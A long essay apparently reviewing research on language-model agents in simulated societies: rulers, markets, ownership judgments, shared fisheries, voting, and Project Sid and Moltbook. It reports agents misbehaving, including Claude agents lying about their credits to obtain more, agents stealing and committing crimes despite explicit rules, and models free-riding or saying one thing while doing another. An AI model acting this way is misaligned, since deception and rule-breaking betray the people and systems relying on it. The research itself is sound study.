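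The researchers compared the results with Thomas Hobbes's theory that people would escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. In all four baseline runs, every agent eventually came under a single ruler. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39% of actions before there was one ruler to 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74%, and trade offers from 13% to 23%.

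The prompt encouraged much of this behaviour. It described the agents as self-centred and unrestrained by ethical considerations, and robbery as often bringing more food and higher status than farming. It also instructed any agent with less than 1 unit of food to rob. Hunger does not explain the early robberies, because ten units of land produce 5 units of food on an average day of farming, five times what an agent eats.

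The prompt also advised victims to give in only after losing to the same robber many times. Agents with longer memories tended to come under a single ruler sooner. This would be expected if they followed the advice, because an agent has to remember its defeats to count them.

The single ruler follows almost automatically from the rules of submission. Nine agents start out independent. Whenever one of them concedes, its subordinates go with it, and the number of independent agents falls by one. No action can raise that number, so if independent agents keep robbing one another and their victims sometimes concede, there will eventually be eight concessions and only one independent agent left.

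The rules also partly imposed peace, since subordinates could not refuse or attack their superior. According to the prompt, the superior would punish robbers from outside the group and anyone who cheated in a trade. But the agents had no separate action for punishing, and nobody could cheat because the software completed every trade that both sides accepted. The warnings may have made agents more willing to trade, but no actual punishment backed them up.

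Dai and colleagues similarly attribute the absence of donations to the self-interested prompts and scarce resources. They also found that changing the numbers for aggressiveness and greed made little difference. A useful follow-up experiment would let subordinates leave their superior and test whether a ruler still emerged and lasted. The current experiment is weak evidence about property because, although subordinates faced fewer robberies overall, their ruler could take as much of their land and food as it liked.

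### The same traders under five sets of rules

Agents with secure possession still need a way to find and agree on trades, and the method they use can change the outcome a great deal. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four language-model buyers and four sellers the same task under five market rules. The buyers valued one unit of a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome is three trades, which create gains of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120.

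| Market rule | Share of possible gains achieved | Trades per round |
|---|---|---|
| Software matches the highest sealed bids with the lowest asking prices | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Traders arrive in random order and accept or post an offer | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Random pairs each exchange one proposal | 56.4% | 1.91 |

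The low figure for random pairs is only partly due to the agents. A buyer who values the good at 100 may meet the seller whose cost is 85, and most of the potential gain is lost. If every pair that could gain from a trade made one, the average total would be 101.25, or 84% of the maximum. The agents missed about a third of the gain that random pairing allowed.

The side that posted prices received the smaller share of the gains from trade. Buyers received 84% when sellers posted the prices, but only 14% when buyers did. In Fruit Market, the agents that made the offers had the advantage instead. Language models may be posting generous prices to secure a deal, whereas the Fruit Market agents had many millions of steps to learn how much they could ask for.

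The ranking of the models also changed with the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all of the possible gains when the software did the matching and 81% in random pairs, close to the ceiling, but only 35% when traders arrived one by one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81% when traders arrived one by one but only 33% in random pairs. A researcher who tested only one market could easily mistake an effect of its rules for a trait of the model.

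Chupilkin ran ten markets of five rounds for each combination of model and rule, all with the same set of values and costs. Agents were instructed not to trade at a loss, and the software carried out the trades. The results therefore show how much the rules of exchange matter once ownership is settled.

### Who owns the amber?

Language models produce judgments about ownership even when it is not settled. For *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 short disputes and asked 108 people in China and 24 models to divide 100 points among the claimants in each. In one dispute, A digs up a piece of amber on a public beach, but a wave carries it off before A can pick it up. B later finds it and takes it.

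On average, a model's answer was about as close to a person's as two people's answers were to each other. In both cases, about 30 of the 100 points would have to move to make the two answers match, compared with only 17 for two models' answers.

The models also divided things more evenly. People typically gave B all 100 points for the amber, as if A had no claim without ever having held it. One group of models gave B about 40 points, and the other gave about 70. When someone made an object out of another person's material, people gave the maker 43 points less if the material was gold than if it was grass, while the models gave 21 points less. In scenarios where recognition by others was stronger, the models gave a later holder 16 points more, while people gave slightly less.

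These scenarios differed in several details at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the material or of recognition. A 70–30 division is also hard to act on, because an agent standing over the amber must either take it or leave it.

### From knowing the rule to respecting it

Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the models act on their judgements, and other work suggests they may not always do so. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a "judgment-action gap", in which a model says an act would be wrong for somebody else and then performs it when placed in the same situation. It cites earlier work in which models answered questions about privacy norms better than they followed those norms when acting as agents.

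*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing ownership. In this simulated town, built by the company Emergence AI, ten agents lived for 15 days and needed credits to recharge their energy. An agent could steal up to 10 credits from another agent nearby. Every agent's instructions mentioned this option and described it as illegal, risky and likely to damage relationships.

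All the agents had the same warning, but their conduct depended heavily on the model. Nobody committed a crime in a town of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, while crimes kept accumulating for the full 15 days in a town of Gemini 3 Flash agents. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town, but they saw the same broad patterns in repeated runs. Their totals combine theft with assault and arson, so the comparison is not only about property. Still, the results show that an explicit rule against stealing and assault does not by itself make agents obey it.

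Grok 4.1 Fast agents also broke these rules less often when they shared a town with other models (0.4% of their actions) than when they lived only with each other (4.6%).

Agents in the well-behaved Claude town never stole credits, but they did lie to get them. The researchers compared what agents said about their credits with the official accounts and confirmed 18 deceptions there, more than in any other town. In almost all of them, an agent told others that it had no credits left and asked them to send one, while its account still held some.

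## When can language-model agents govern a shared resource?

The Claude agents that lied to get credits took them from particular lenders, who could have refused, but nobody can refuse an agent access to a shared resource. In Perolat's orchard, the learners stripped the trees before they found any remedy. Language-model agents can discuss the danger of overuse beforehand, and in some experiments they can also vote, punish one another or pass laws.

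### Five fishers and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation on which most of these experiments are based. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, and everyone then sees what each agent took. The agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months.

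The group can take 50 tons from a full lake every month, or 10 tons per agent, and the lake will refill. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the stock drops to 40 and recovers to 80, then drops to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons and empty the lake. Each agent would collect 120 tons over the year if everyone kept to 10 tons a month, but only 20 if they split the whole lake evenly in the first month. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for shepherds on a pasture and factory owners on a river.

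Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models from 2024 or earlier, with five runs of each version. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) report that the resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and version, which makes the models look slightly worse than they were. GPT-4o, the best of them, lasted the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, and five models had 25 such runs between them. The two combinations not counted as collapses contain only ten runs, so at least 15 successful runs came from combinations that were. But most of the other models never lasted the year, and several emptied the resource in the first month of every run.

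### What talking added

Piatti and colleagues removed conversation from runs with the four most successful models and found that the agents overused the resource by 22%. When the agents could talk, they usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. About 54% of what they said was negotiation and 45% was sharing information. Excuses and punishment together made up only 1%, even though the agents had no way to punish except with words.

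Part of the benefit may have come from help with the arithmetic. When the researchers asked models individually how much to catch, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Accuracy on this question statistically accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. The 2024 scores therefore measured foresight at least as much as willingness to hold back.

The researchers also tried universalization, the moral test of considering what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence also included the sustainable amount, which many models could not calculate for themselves. Giving other groups only that number would show whether the number or the moral reasoning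 helped.

*Kant-Q* (2026) builds a similar idea into reinforcement learning. Its agents look for a Kantian equilibrium, in which no agent would want everybody to change their behaviour in the same way. In a simplified version of the fishery, with eight possible catches and eleven possible states of the lake, they learned to take 10 tons each and lasted all 12 months. Each agent judges a catch as if everyone would take the same amount, so it never considers taking more than the others and no longer faces a dilemma. The designers supplied that way of judging, so the result does not show selfish learners discovering restraint.

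### Later models

Recent models can do much better than the 2024 scores suggest. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), GPT-5 survived all 12 rounds of a related game in each of five runs and scored perfectly on efficiency. But GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini also survived every run. Since GPT-4o had failed in almost half of its original GovSim runs, some of the improvement must come from differences between the games or the instructions.

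Many models still fail in a harder fishery. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, required each agent to obtain 7 tons per round, from its catch or savings, or drop out permanently. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played five runs each with a lake that could easily feed everyone. Every agent survived to the end in 52.5% of these runs.

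Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 agents failed in opposite ways. The Haiku agents fished out the lake in fewer than three rounds on average. The Mistral agents never took more than the lake could replace, and it lasted all 12 rounds in every run, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived, and the others starved while there were still fish in the lake.

Selfishness does not fully explain the overuse either. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares groups of language models with players in an economic model who care only about their own returns. Players who value the future enough preserve the resource without cooperating, because each wants something left to harvest later. The language-model groups drained a shared reserve that these selfish players would have sustained.

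### Choosing a group that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied contributions to a public good. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Each agent then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. The software multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the members of that group:

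payoff = 20 − own contribution + 1.6 × (all contributions) / (group size)

With all seven agents in one group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. An agent that contributes nothing while the others give everything gains about 15.4 tokens by holding back. In the group with sanctions, members could spend a token to take 3 from another member or to give it 1. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing the free rider, it would lose 18 tokens, more than it gained by holding back. But each of the six would keep more tokens by leaving the punishment to the others.

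The researchers tested models that write out extended reasoning before answering (the o1 and o3 models below) and models that do not.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
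| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

In the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, some reasoning models worked out the selfish strategy and followed it. The paper's conclusion that reasoning models struggle to cooperate seems too broad, because o3-mini with medium reasoning never free-rode and the models differ in much besides reasoning. The instructions gave the models no goal, so the selfish ones must have chosen to maximise their own payoffs or picked up that habit in training.

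The cooperative models also differed from people in how they used sanctions. In the human experiment that inspired this one, participants punished about 1.7 times for every reward they gave. GPT-4o almost never punished, and Llama gave far more rewards than punishments. Favoring rewards saved tokens, because a reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment takes a total of four tokens from the punisher and its target and destroys them. With high reasoning, o3-mini punished nearly as often as it rewarded and earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 agents would earn if nobody contributed or punished. GPT-4o contributed only slightly more than o3-mini and earned 48.

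Here the researchers created both groups, set the price of each sanction and provided an anonymous record of what everyone had done. The agents chose which group to join, how much to give and whom to sanction. They could not change the sanctions or make a rule about when to use them.

### Voting on a norm

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let agents write the rule themselves. They also wanted to prevent models from simply repeating strategies they had read about, so they did not tell agents how catches translated into payoffs. Agents had to work this out from experience in a fishery where the stock R left after the harvest grows to

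R + rR(1 − R/K)

Growth is greatest when the lake is half full, at rK/4 per round, where r is the growth rate and K is the most the lake can hold. That is 5% of the lake's capacity in the harsh version (r = 0.2) and 15% in the rich version (r = 0.6).

Each agent began with a short belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". It could punish another agent at a loss to itself, and it saw how well some of the others were doing. At the end of each round, every agent proposed a norm in a sentence or so, and the group voted. The software showed the winning norm to everyone but did not enforce it, so the agents had to judge for themselves who had broken it.

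The researchers removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average with neither, 18 with only the information, and 27 with only the vote. Groups that started with selfish beliefs and had only the vote lasted 38 rounds.

Information about successful peers probably added little because overfishing is profitable at first. An agent that copies whoever has earned most may copy the one damaging the lake most. A vote, much like the universalization sentence, directs agents' attention to what everyone should do, but with a vote they have to work out the limit themselves. Voting did not help every model equally. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 17 rounds, while groups of the other two models in this test averaged 32.

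Gupta and colleagues built in voting and punishment, while the agents wrote the norm and decided whom to punish. The researchers did not run the language models without punishment, so its contribution is unknown. In a separate simulation with agents that followed fixed rules, cooperation declined rapidly after the researchers switched punishment off.

### Laws that agents write for themselves

In Rehm's experiment, the software enforced whatever laws the agents passed, whereas voters in that fishery could ignore the norm they had approved. After each harvest, agents discussed the situation and could propose a law written as a short Python program. The software tested each law on a copy of the world, returned any errors to the agent that proposed it for correction, and showed the other agents a summary of the law along with its immediate effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically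 every round until the agents repealed or amended it.

Many systems leave making and enforcing laws to a separate authority. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a language model outside the group to review lawsuits and change the law, while other models judge cases and set penalties. Rehm's agents wrote their own laws, but only with the tools he gave them. A law could limit catches, set fines, move savings, use a common treasury or remove a member. It could not create fish or set a catch limit that would starve an agent.

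Rehm compared groups with and without this power in three lake fisheries, running each combination 40 times. All three lakes started full, but two then lost some of their capacity.

| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round at the end | Catch five agents need | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strained | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
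| Fatal | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

The last two columns give the share of runs that reached round 12 without an agent starving. Rehm calls the community in such a run intact, even if it expelled members.

Self-government raised this share by 22.5 percentage points under abundance. The evidence is only suggestive, because the p-value of 0.035 rose to 0.211 after correction for the six comparisons of this kind. Much of the gain came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from no successes to four in five runs, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one. Without Haiku, the average gain would have been about 14 points.

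A group like Haiku's probably needed a catch limit, since its agents had been overfishing a lake that could feed them all. Limits were the most common kind of proposal across the three fisheries, and 35% of them passed. In the fatal fishery, no catch limit could have fed all five agents, because together they needed 35 tons and only 28 were available.

### Who has to leave

Since 28 tons can feed four agents at 7 tons each, a group could save itself by expelling one member while the lake was still full. Agents often proposed expulsion. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 17% of proposals across the three fisheries, but only 1.6% of these laws passed. In the fatal fishery, 91 of the 118 such laws would have removed at least two agents, often including the law's author, and voters rejected all but one of these. Some authors may have proposed removals too late for one departure to be enough.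 The community stayed intact in all seven runs where the first removal came within the first three rounds, but in only one of the six where it came in the second half. Timing may not fully explain this difference, because healthier groups may also have acted earlier.

Rehm tested the voting separately by showing models the same law with small changes. When the preview named an agent to be expelled immediately, 8% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion was delayed to a later round, which the preview did not show, 55% were in favour. Two-thirds of these voters mentioned the expulsion in their written reasons, so most had not missed it. When the ballot also named the agent who would later be expelled, approval dropped to 33%.

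One sentence in the instructions could have an even larger effect. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a note about duty to the community, but only 2.5% of the time after a note about self-interest. It would be hard to call either result evidence of a stable cooperative disposition.

Three changes to the fatal fishery raised survival above the original 2.5%, by different routes:

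| Change | No starvation | How groups succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | Removed members in all 11 successful runs |
| A treasury with 100 units | 27.5% | Kept all five members in 10 of 11 successful runs |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% | Could expel members without a vote |

The treasury held enough to cover the whole shortage. A shortage of 7 tons per round for 12 rounds is 84 tons, and the lake did not start out short. Most groups still failed, because they had to both keep the lake healthy and pass a law to distribute the reserve. Extended reasoning helped, which is a useful counterexample to *Corrupted by Reasoning* because Rehm turned reasoning on in the same models instead of comparing different ones. Reasoning may help an agent find a selfish strategy in one game and see what the group needs in another.

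### A town with a constitution

Emergence World, the simulated town where some agents stole and others lied about their credits, gave its ten agents far more freedom. According to Akkil and colleagues, the agents had more than 120 tools for moving, talking, working, researching and writing, and could see real weather and news. Some tools worked only in certain places. For example, agents had to go to the town hall to propose a law or vote. A proposal with 70% of the votes could change the constitution, distribute shared resources, or punish or delete an agent. Agents could also write new tools and ask the town to approve them.

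The researchers provided all of these mechanisms, along with a constitution that banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. They ran one town for each of four models and a fifth with a mixture of models. The crime totals for Grok and GPT-5-mini come from Akkil and colleagues' summary on the company's website.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
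| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 32 new articles in the constitution |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 12 new articles |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 15 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | A few proposals, no new articles |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | Proposals, but no votes |

The two towns that died out had very different amounts of crime. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but failed to do what they needed to survive. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published logs and concluded that the deaths in Emergence World also appear to have come from lack of energy rather than crime.

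Claude agents added the most articles to their constitution, but 98% of their votes were in favour. Ten copies of one model may agree because they are alike, so these votes are little evidence of whether their procedures could settle a real conflict. Passing a law also did not guarantee that it would have any effect. The mixed town approved a new member named Lux, prepared a welcome for it and published a letter to it, but Lux never appeared. Across all five towns, agents added only two new tools, and neither was widely used.

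Each row of the table describes a single run. Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times", but they do not give the number of runs or the spread of results. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt a smaller version of the town, because the original software is not public, and used a later Grok model for its agents. In three runs under the same rules, crimes ranged from 0 to 33, and between two and seven agents survived. The rebuilt town differs in many details, but that much variation is a good reason to want the number of runs and the spread of results for the original towns.

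The rebuilt town also shows how much one agent's instructions can matter. In one set of 26 runs, an agent called Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes. Its profile, taken from the original town, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The Claude town used the same profiles and had no crimes, so the model matters as well. But violence in a Grok town is not evidence that Grok agents become violent without encouragement.

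Reports of crime had no effect in the original town. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues let proven reports lead to sanctions, agents committed 267 crimes over five runs, compared with 191 without sanctions. Anchor committed almost all of the 267. The other agents' crimes fell from 39 to 18, which is consistent with deterrence, though five runs are too few to establish it. In a later set of runs, sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime within an hour of simulated time.

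### Ostrom's conditions

Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations, often without dividing them into private property or handing them to the state. These lasting commons shared several features, including clear boundaries around the resource and its users, monitoring, sanctions that start small and grow with repeated offences, and a say in the rules for the people who must follow them. The experiments provide these features to very different degrees.

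| Study | Who belongs | Monitoring | Sanctions | Say in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Fixed | Software publishes every catch | Words only | Agents talk, but cannot bind each other |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Agents choose a group each round | Software publishes every choice | Fixed prices; agents choose targets | Choice of group only |
| Gupta and colleagues | Fixed | Agents see some of the others | Fixed penalty; agents choose targets | Agents write and vote on a norm |
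| Rehm | Agents can expel members | Software records every catch | Agents can write fines into law | Agents write and vote on laws |
| Akkil and colleagues | Agents can vote to add or remove members | Agents can report crimes, with no effect | Possible by a 70% vote | Agents amend the constitution |

Piatti and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when a group's boundary opens. After three months, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents. It was instructed to maximise its own profit and didn't know what the others had agreed. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. The four agents had no way to keep the newcomer out, but in some runs they persuaded it to take less, so talking could partly replace a boundary.

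Monitoring took no effort in the fisheries, because the software reported catches accurately. Fishers on a real lake have to watch one another or pay somebody to do it, which creates the same free-riding problem as punishment. Agents may neglect monitoring if it is left to them. In the rebuilt town, reporting a crime at first required a trip to the police station, and victims reported only 43 of the 267 crimes in the runs with sanctions.

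None of the five studies compares graduated sanctions with fixed ones. Rehm's agents could have written a law with rising fines, but his analysis does not separate such laws from others. This is a large gap because a small first penalty is useful when a member has made a mistake or, like Piatti's newcomer, does not know the rule.

The evidence is strongest for giving agents a say in the rules, and it comes from Gupta's votes and Rehm's abundant fishery. But in both cases the groups that voted also had a rule, while the groups that didn't vote often had none, so the benefit could have come from having a catch limit, regardless of who chose it. In Rehm's fatal fishery, groups did no worse, and possibly better, when one agent could pass laws alone than when they voted. A researcher could test whether participation itself matters by imposing a law that one group wrote on another group of the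 same model, then checking whether the second group complies as well and lasts as long as the first.

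## How much do these simulations prove about the causes of institutions?

In Gupta's and Rehm's simulations, fishers did better when they could vote. Inferring from this that voting makes fisheries last is a much smaller step than inferring that real fishing villages hold meetings for that reason. The second inference is a claim about history, and different causes can produce the same result.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, use Thomas Schelling's model of segregation from the early 1970s to illustrate the limits of what a simulation can prove about causes. In the model, a city separates into two groups because residents move away from neighbours unlike themselves. Real cities also had redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in Black districts, and other forms of structural racism. The model shows that residents'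 preferences would be enough to divide a city, but it does not show what divided any actual one. Simulations of norms and markets have the same limit, and for many of them it is also doubtful whether the proposed cause was at work even inside the simulation.

### Five runs

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same program can end differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of one algorithm controlling a simulated running robot, all with identical settings. The researchers split the runs into two sets of five and found a significant difference between the sets' averages (p = 0.0016), although the sets differed only by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, on a set of Atari games, comparing summary scores from five runs per game produces false positives more than half the time.

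Those programs learned alone. When several agents learn together, a chance event early in one agent's training can also change what the others learn. Yet *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) found that studies using a popular StarCraft benchmark typically used about five runs, and it recommended ten.

Five runs can be enough when the effect is large. Suppose trade appears in all five runs with a campfire and in none of five without one. If the campfire made no difference, chance would produce such a clean split once in 126 times. If trade instead appears in three of the five runs with the campfire and one of the five without, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. In these calculations, a population of sixteen agents counts as one result, because the agents learn together.

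The learning algorithm and the length of the run can each matter as much as chance. A2C failed in Fruit Market, and Axelrod's norm usually collapsed when the simulation ran longer than he had run it. Hertz and colleagues add that some studies let agents share all or part of one neural network, which can change what a result means. If a habit spreads through a shared network, as trading could in the AI Economist, its spread is not evidence that agents imitate or persuade each other.

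### Adjusting the world until it works

Designers seldom get a simulated world right the first time. Vinitsky and colleagues, for example, changed their colouring rule after agents found a way to avoid looking like free riders. Such changes are normal, but they mean that the published version is often the one that produced an interesting result. Larooij and Törnberg quote John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters, meaning that a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything. They also report that researchers could almost never replicate older agent-based models, and that some findings turned out to be software bugs.

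Readers can better judge how a simulation was tuned when they see what failed. Johanson and colleagues reported the versions of Fruit Market in which no agents traded, and Vaid preregistered his experiments.

A designer can also rule out an outcome without noticing. Hertz and colleagues point out that long-lasting fisheries mostly regulate where, when and how people fish rather than how much they catch. In GovSim, agents choose only how much to catch. They cannot invent a closed season or reserve a stretch of shore, so the quotas they agree on are poor evidence about the rules real fishers would choose.

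### Agents that have read the textbook

Language models are trained on text that describes many of the experiments researchers run on them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this problem about the game in which groups of models settled on one letter. They described the game to fourteen models, ten times each. Most gave answers that identified it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a choice that had worked, and many also predicted that all players would end up making the same choice. A group of such models may therefore be reproducing a textbook result. Barrie and Törnberg also objected to a rule in the simulation's code that favours the last choice that matched.

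*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* defends that rule as a standard part of the game and answers the main objection by pointing to group size. When the researchers asked the models whom they were playing, the models always described a single opponent. The best plan against one opponent is to keep the first letter that works. In a group with changing partners, that plan would leave different pairs stuck on different letters, but the groups converged. This is good evidence that the models were not simply reciting the outcome for the group.

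Recall is a bigger threat in games with a famous answer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The reply describes an informal test of this game in early 2024, in which most models' outputs cited published research as the basis for their choices. The prisoner's dilemma and the shared fishery are famous too. People have a milder form of the problem. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook equilibrium.

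### The same instructions in bullet points

A language model's behaviour can also depend on details that people wouldn't normally consider part of the environment, such as the layout of its instructions. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent's instructions described it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, but the layout varied, with 30 runs of each version. With gpt-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower when the description was in bullet points than when it was in a paragraph.

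The same change made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. For comparison, contracts, the most successful mechanism in Tewolde and colleagues' games, raised the models' results by 73 points on a different measure.

Rearranging the record of earlier rounds had little effect. Describing the same payoffs in moral terms made agents cooperate more, but this is less worrying because moral language might well sway people too.

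Comparing two versions of a world is still fair if both use the same prompt, but the prompt can hide an effect. When bullet points in the prompt have already pushed cooperation close to zero, removing punishment cannot lower it much further, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that punishment does not matter.

### What Project Sid supplied

*Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, tried to grow a society of language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. It reported that the agents took up different jobs, changed their tax law and spread a religion. Altera ran worlds with more than 1,000 agents, but these overloaded the server, and some agents stopped responding at times. The results on religion and popular culture come from a single run with 500 agents, and the experiments on jobs and taxes used about 30 agents per run.

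| Result | What Altera supplied | What it left to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | A shared goal, the locations of useful places, and a prompt to choose a subgoal | Which job each agent took |
| Taxes | A 20% tax, collection times, chests, a voting procedure and three campaigners | How much to pay, what to propose and how to vote |
| Religion | The doctrine and 20 priests with instructions to spread it | Whether to take it up |
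| Popular culture | Six towns and randomly generated personalities | Which topics caught on, and where |

The evidence on jobs is the most interesting, because the 30 agents in each village started with the same personality and no assigned roles, yet they took up different jobs and most kept them. Farmers gathered seeds, for example, and guards made fences. When Altera removed the component that let agents keep track of one another, their roles became more alike and didn't last.

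Part of this stability came from the prompt, which told agents to keep their subgoal unless they had accomplished it or had none. Another language model assigned the job titles afterwards, based on the agents' stated goals. One "engineer" wanted to automate farming, and Altera concedes it could equally count as a farmer. The agents divided up the work, but the variety of job titles probably exaggerates how specialised they were.

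In the tax experiment, Altera gave each of the 25 taxpayers an occupation. In some runs, it also added campaigners against the tax, whose instructions described the 20% rate as far too high and suggested 5–10%. In one of these runs, the agents changed the law to 5–10%, and average payments fell from 20% of an agent's possessions to 9%. When Altera ignored the vote and kept the old law, payments did not change. With four runs of each version, this is decent evidence that agents respond to the text of a law. There were no police, so fear of punishment does not explain why they paid. Language models are trained to follow written instructions, and a law in the prompt looks much like an instruction. The experiment does not explain how a group without taxes would come to have them.

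The religion was Pastafarianism, a real-world parody that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Altera counted an agent as a convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" in conversation, so an agent that used either term to complain about the priests would also count. Converts kept that status permanently, so the total could never fall. It was still rising after two hours, which shows that agents were talking about the religion, but not that they believed in it or behaved differently because of it.

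Altera knew that its agents could say one thing and do another. In one example, an agent asked for a pickaxe replies "Sure thing!" and then goes exploring, because one call to the language model writes its speech and another chooses its action. To fix this, Altera added a central component that makes a decision first and passes it to both calls. Even so, the evidence for religion comes from what agents said, and the job titles come from their stated goals. The tax results are more convincing because Altera measured what agents put in the chests.

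Altera, which ran Project Sid, acknowledges that agents trained on human knowledge cannot show how democracy or money would first emerge. The project is better evidence that language models can operate institutions they already know about.

### What simulations can do

Historical evidence cannot settle these questions alone either, and staged experiments with people have their own problems. Hertz and colleagues point to elaborate experiments in earlier social psychology, such as the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played prisoners and guards. Such experiments are hard to replicate, the staff can influence the participants, and a large effort may yield only one data point. A simulation is easy to repeat, and people can play in the same world as the artificial agents, as they did in Clean Up. Building one also exposes assumptions that a verbal theory can leave out, as Johanson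 and colleagues found when they had to specify how their farmers would exchange goods.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the case for simulating people with language models in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. In the largest test they reviewed, GPT-4's predictions for 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans accounted for 91% of the variation in average effects after correction for measurement error, compared with 84% for predictions by members of the public. However, the test did not separate out the results that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful. It also covered only how individuals respond to a survey, so it provides little evidence about what people in a group will do to one another over many months.

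Anthis and colleagues recommend current models for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm. One obstacle they describe is lack of variety. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and earns that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. Models almost always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. A village of near-identical agents may have fewer disagreements than a human one, so its institutions are tested less severely.

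Checking a simulation against human data works best when the human experiment has already been run. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) notes that simulations of new social phenomena often have no human results to compare with. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which the simulation must reproduce known findings before it makes new predictions. Reproducing known findings is weaker evidence if the model's training data included them, so the new predictions matter more.

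### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents working on behalf of people, provides a check outside the laboratory. Within days of its opening in late January 2026, agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, debated their own consciousness and written manifestos against humanity. Many news reports treated this as the agents' own doing.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify which agents acted without human prompting. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, whereas people can prompt them at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores about 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with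 at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced. Li also traced six widely reported themes to their earliest posts, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

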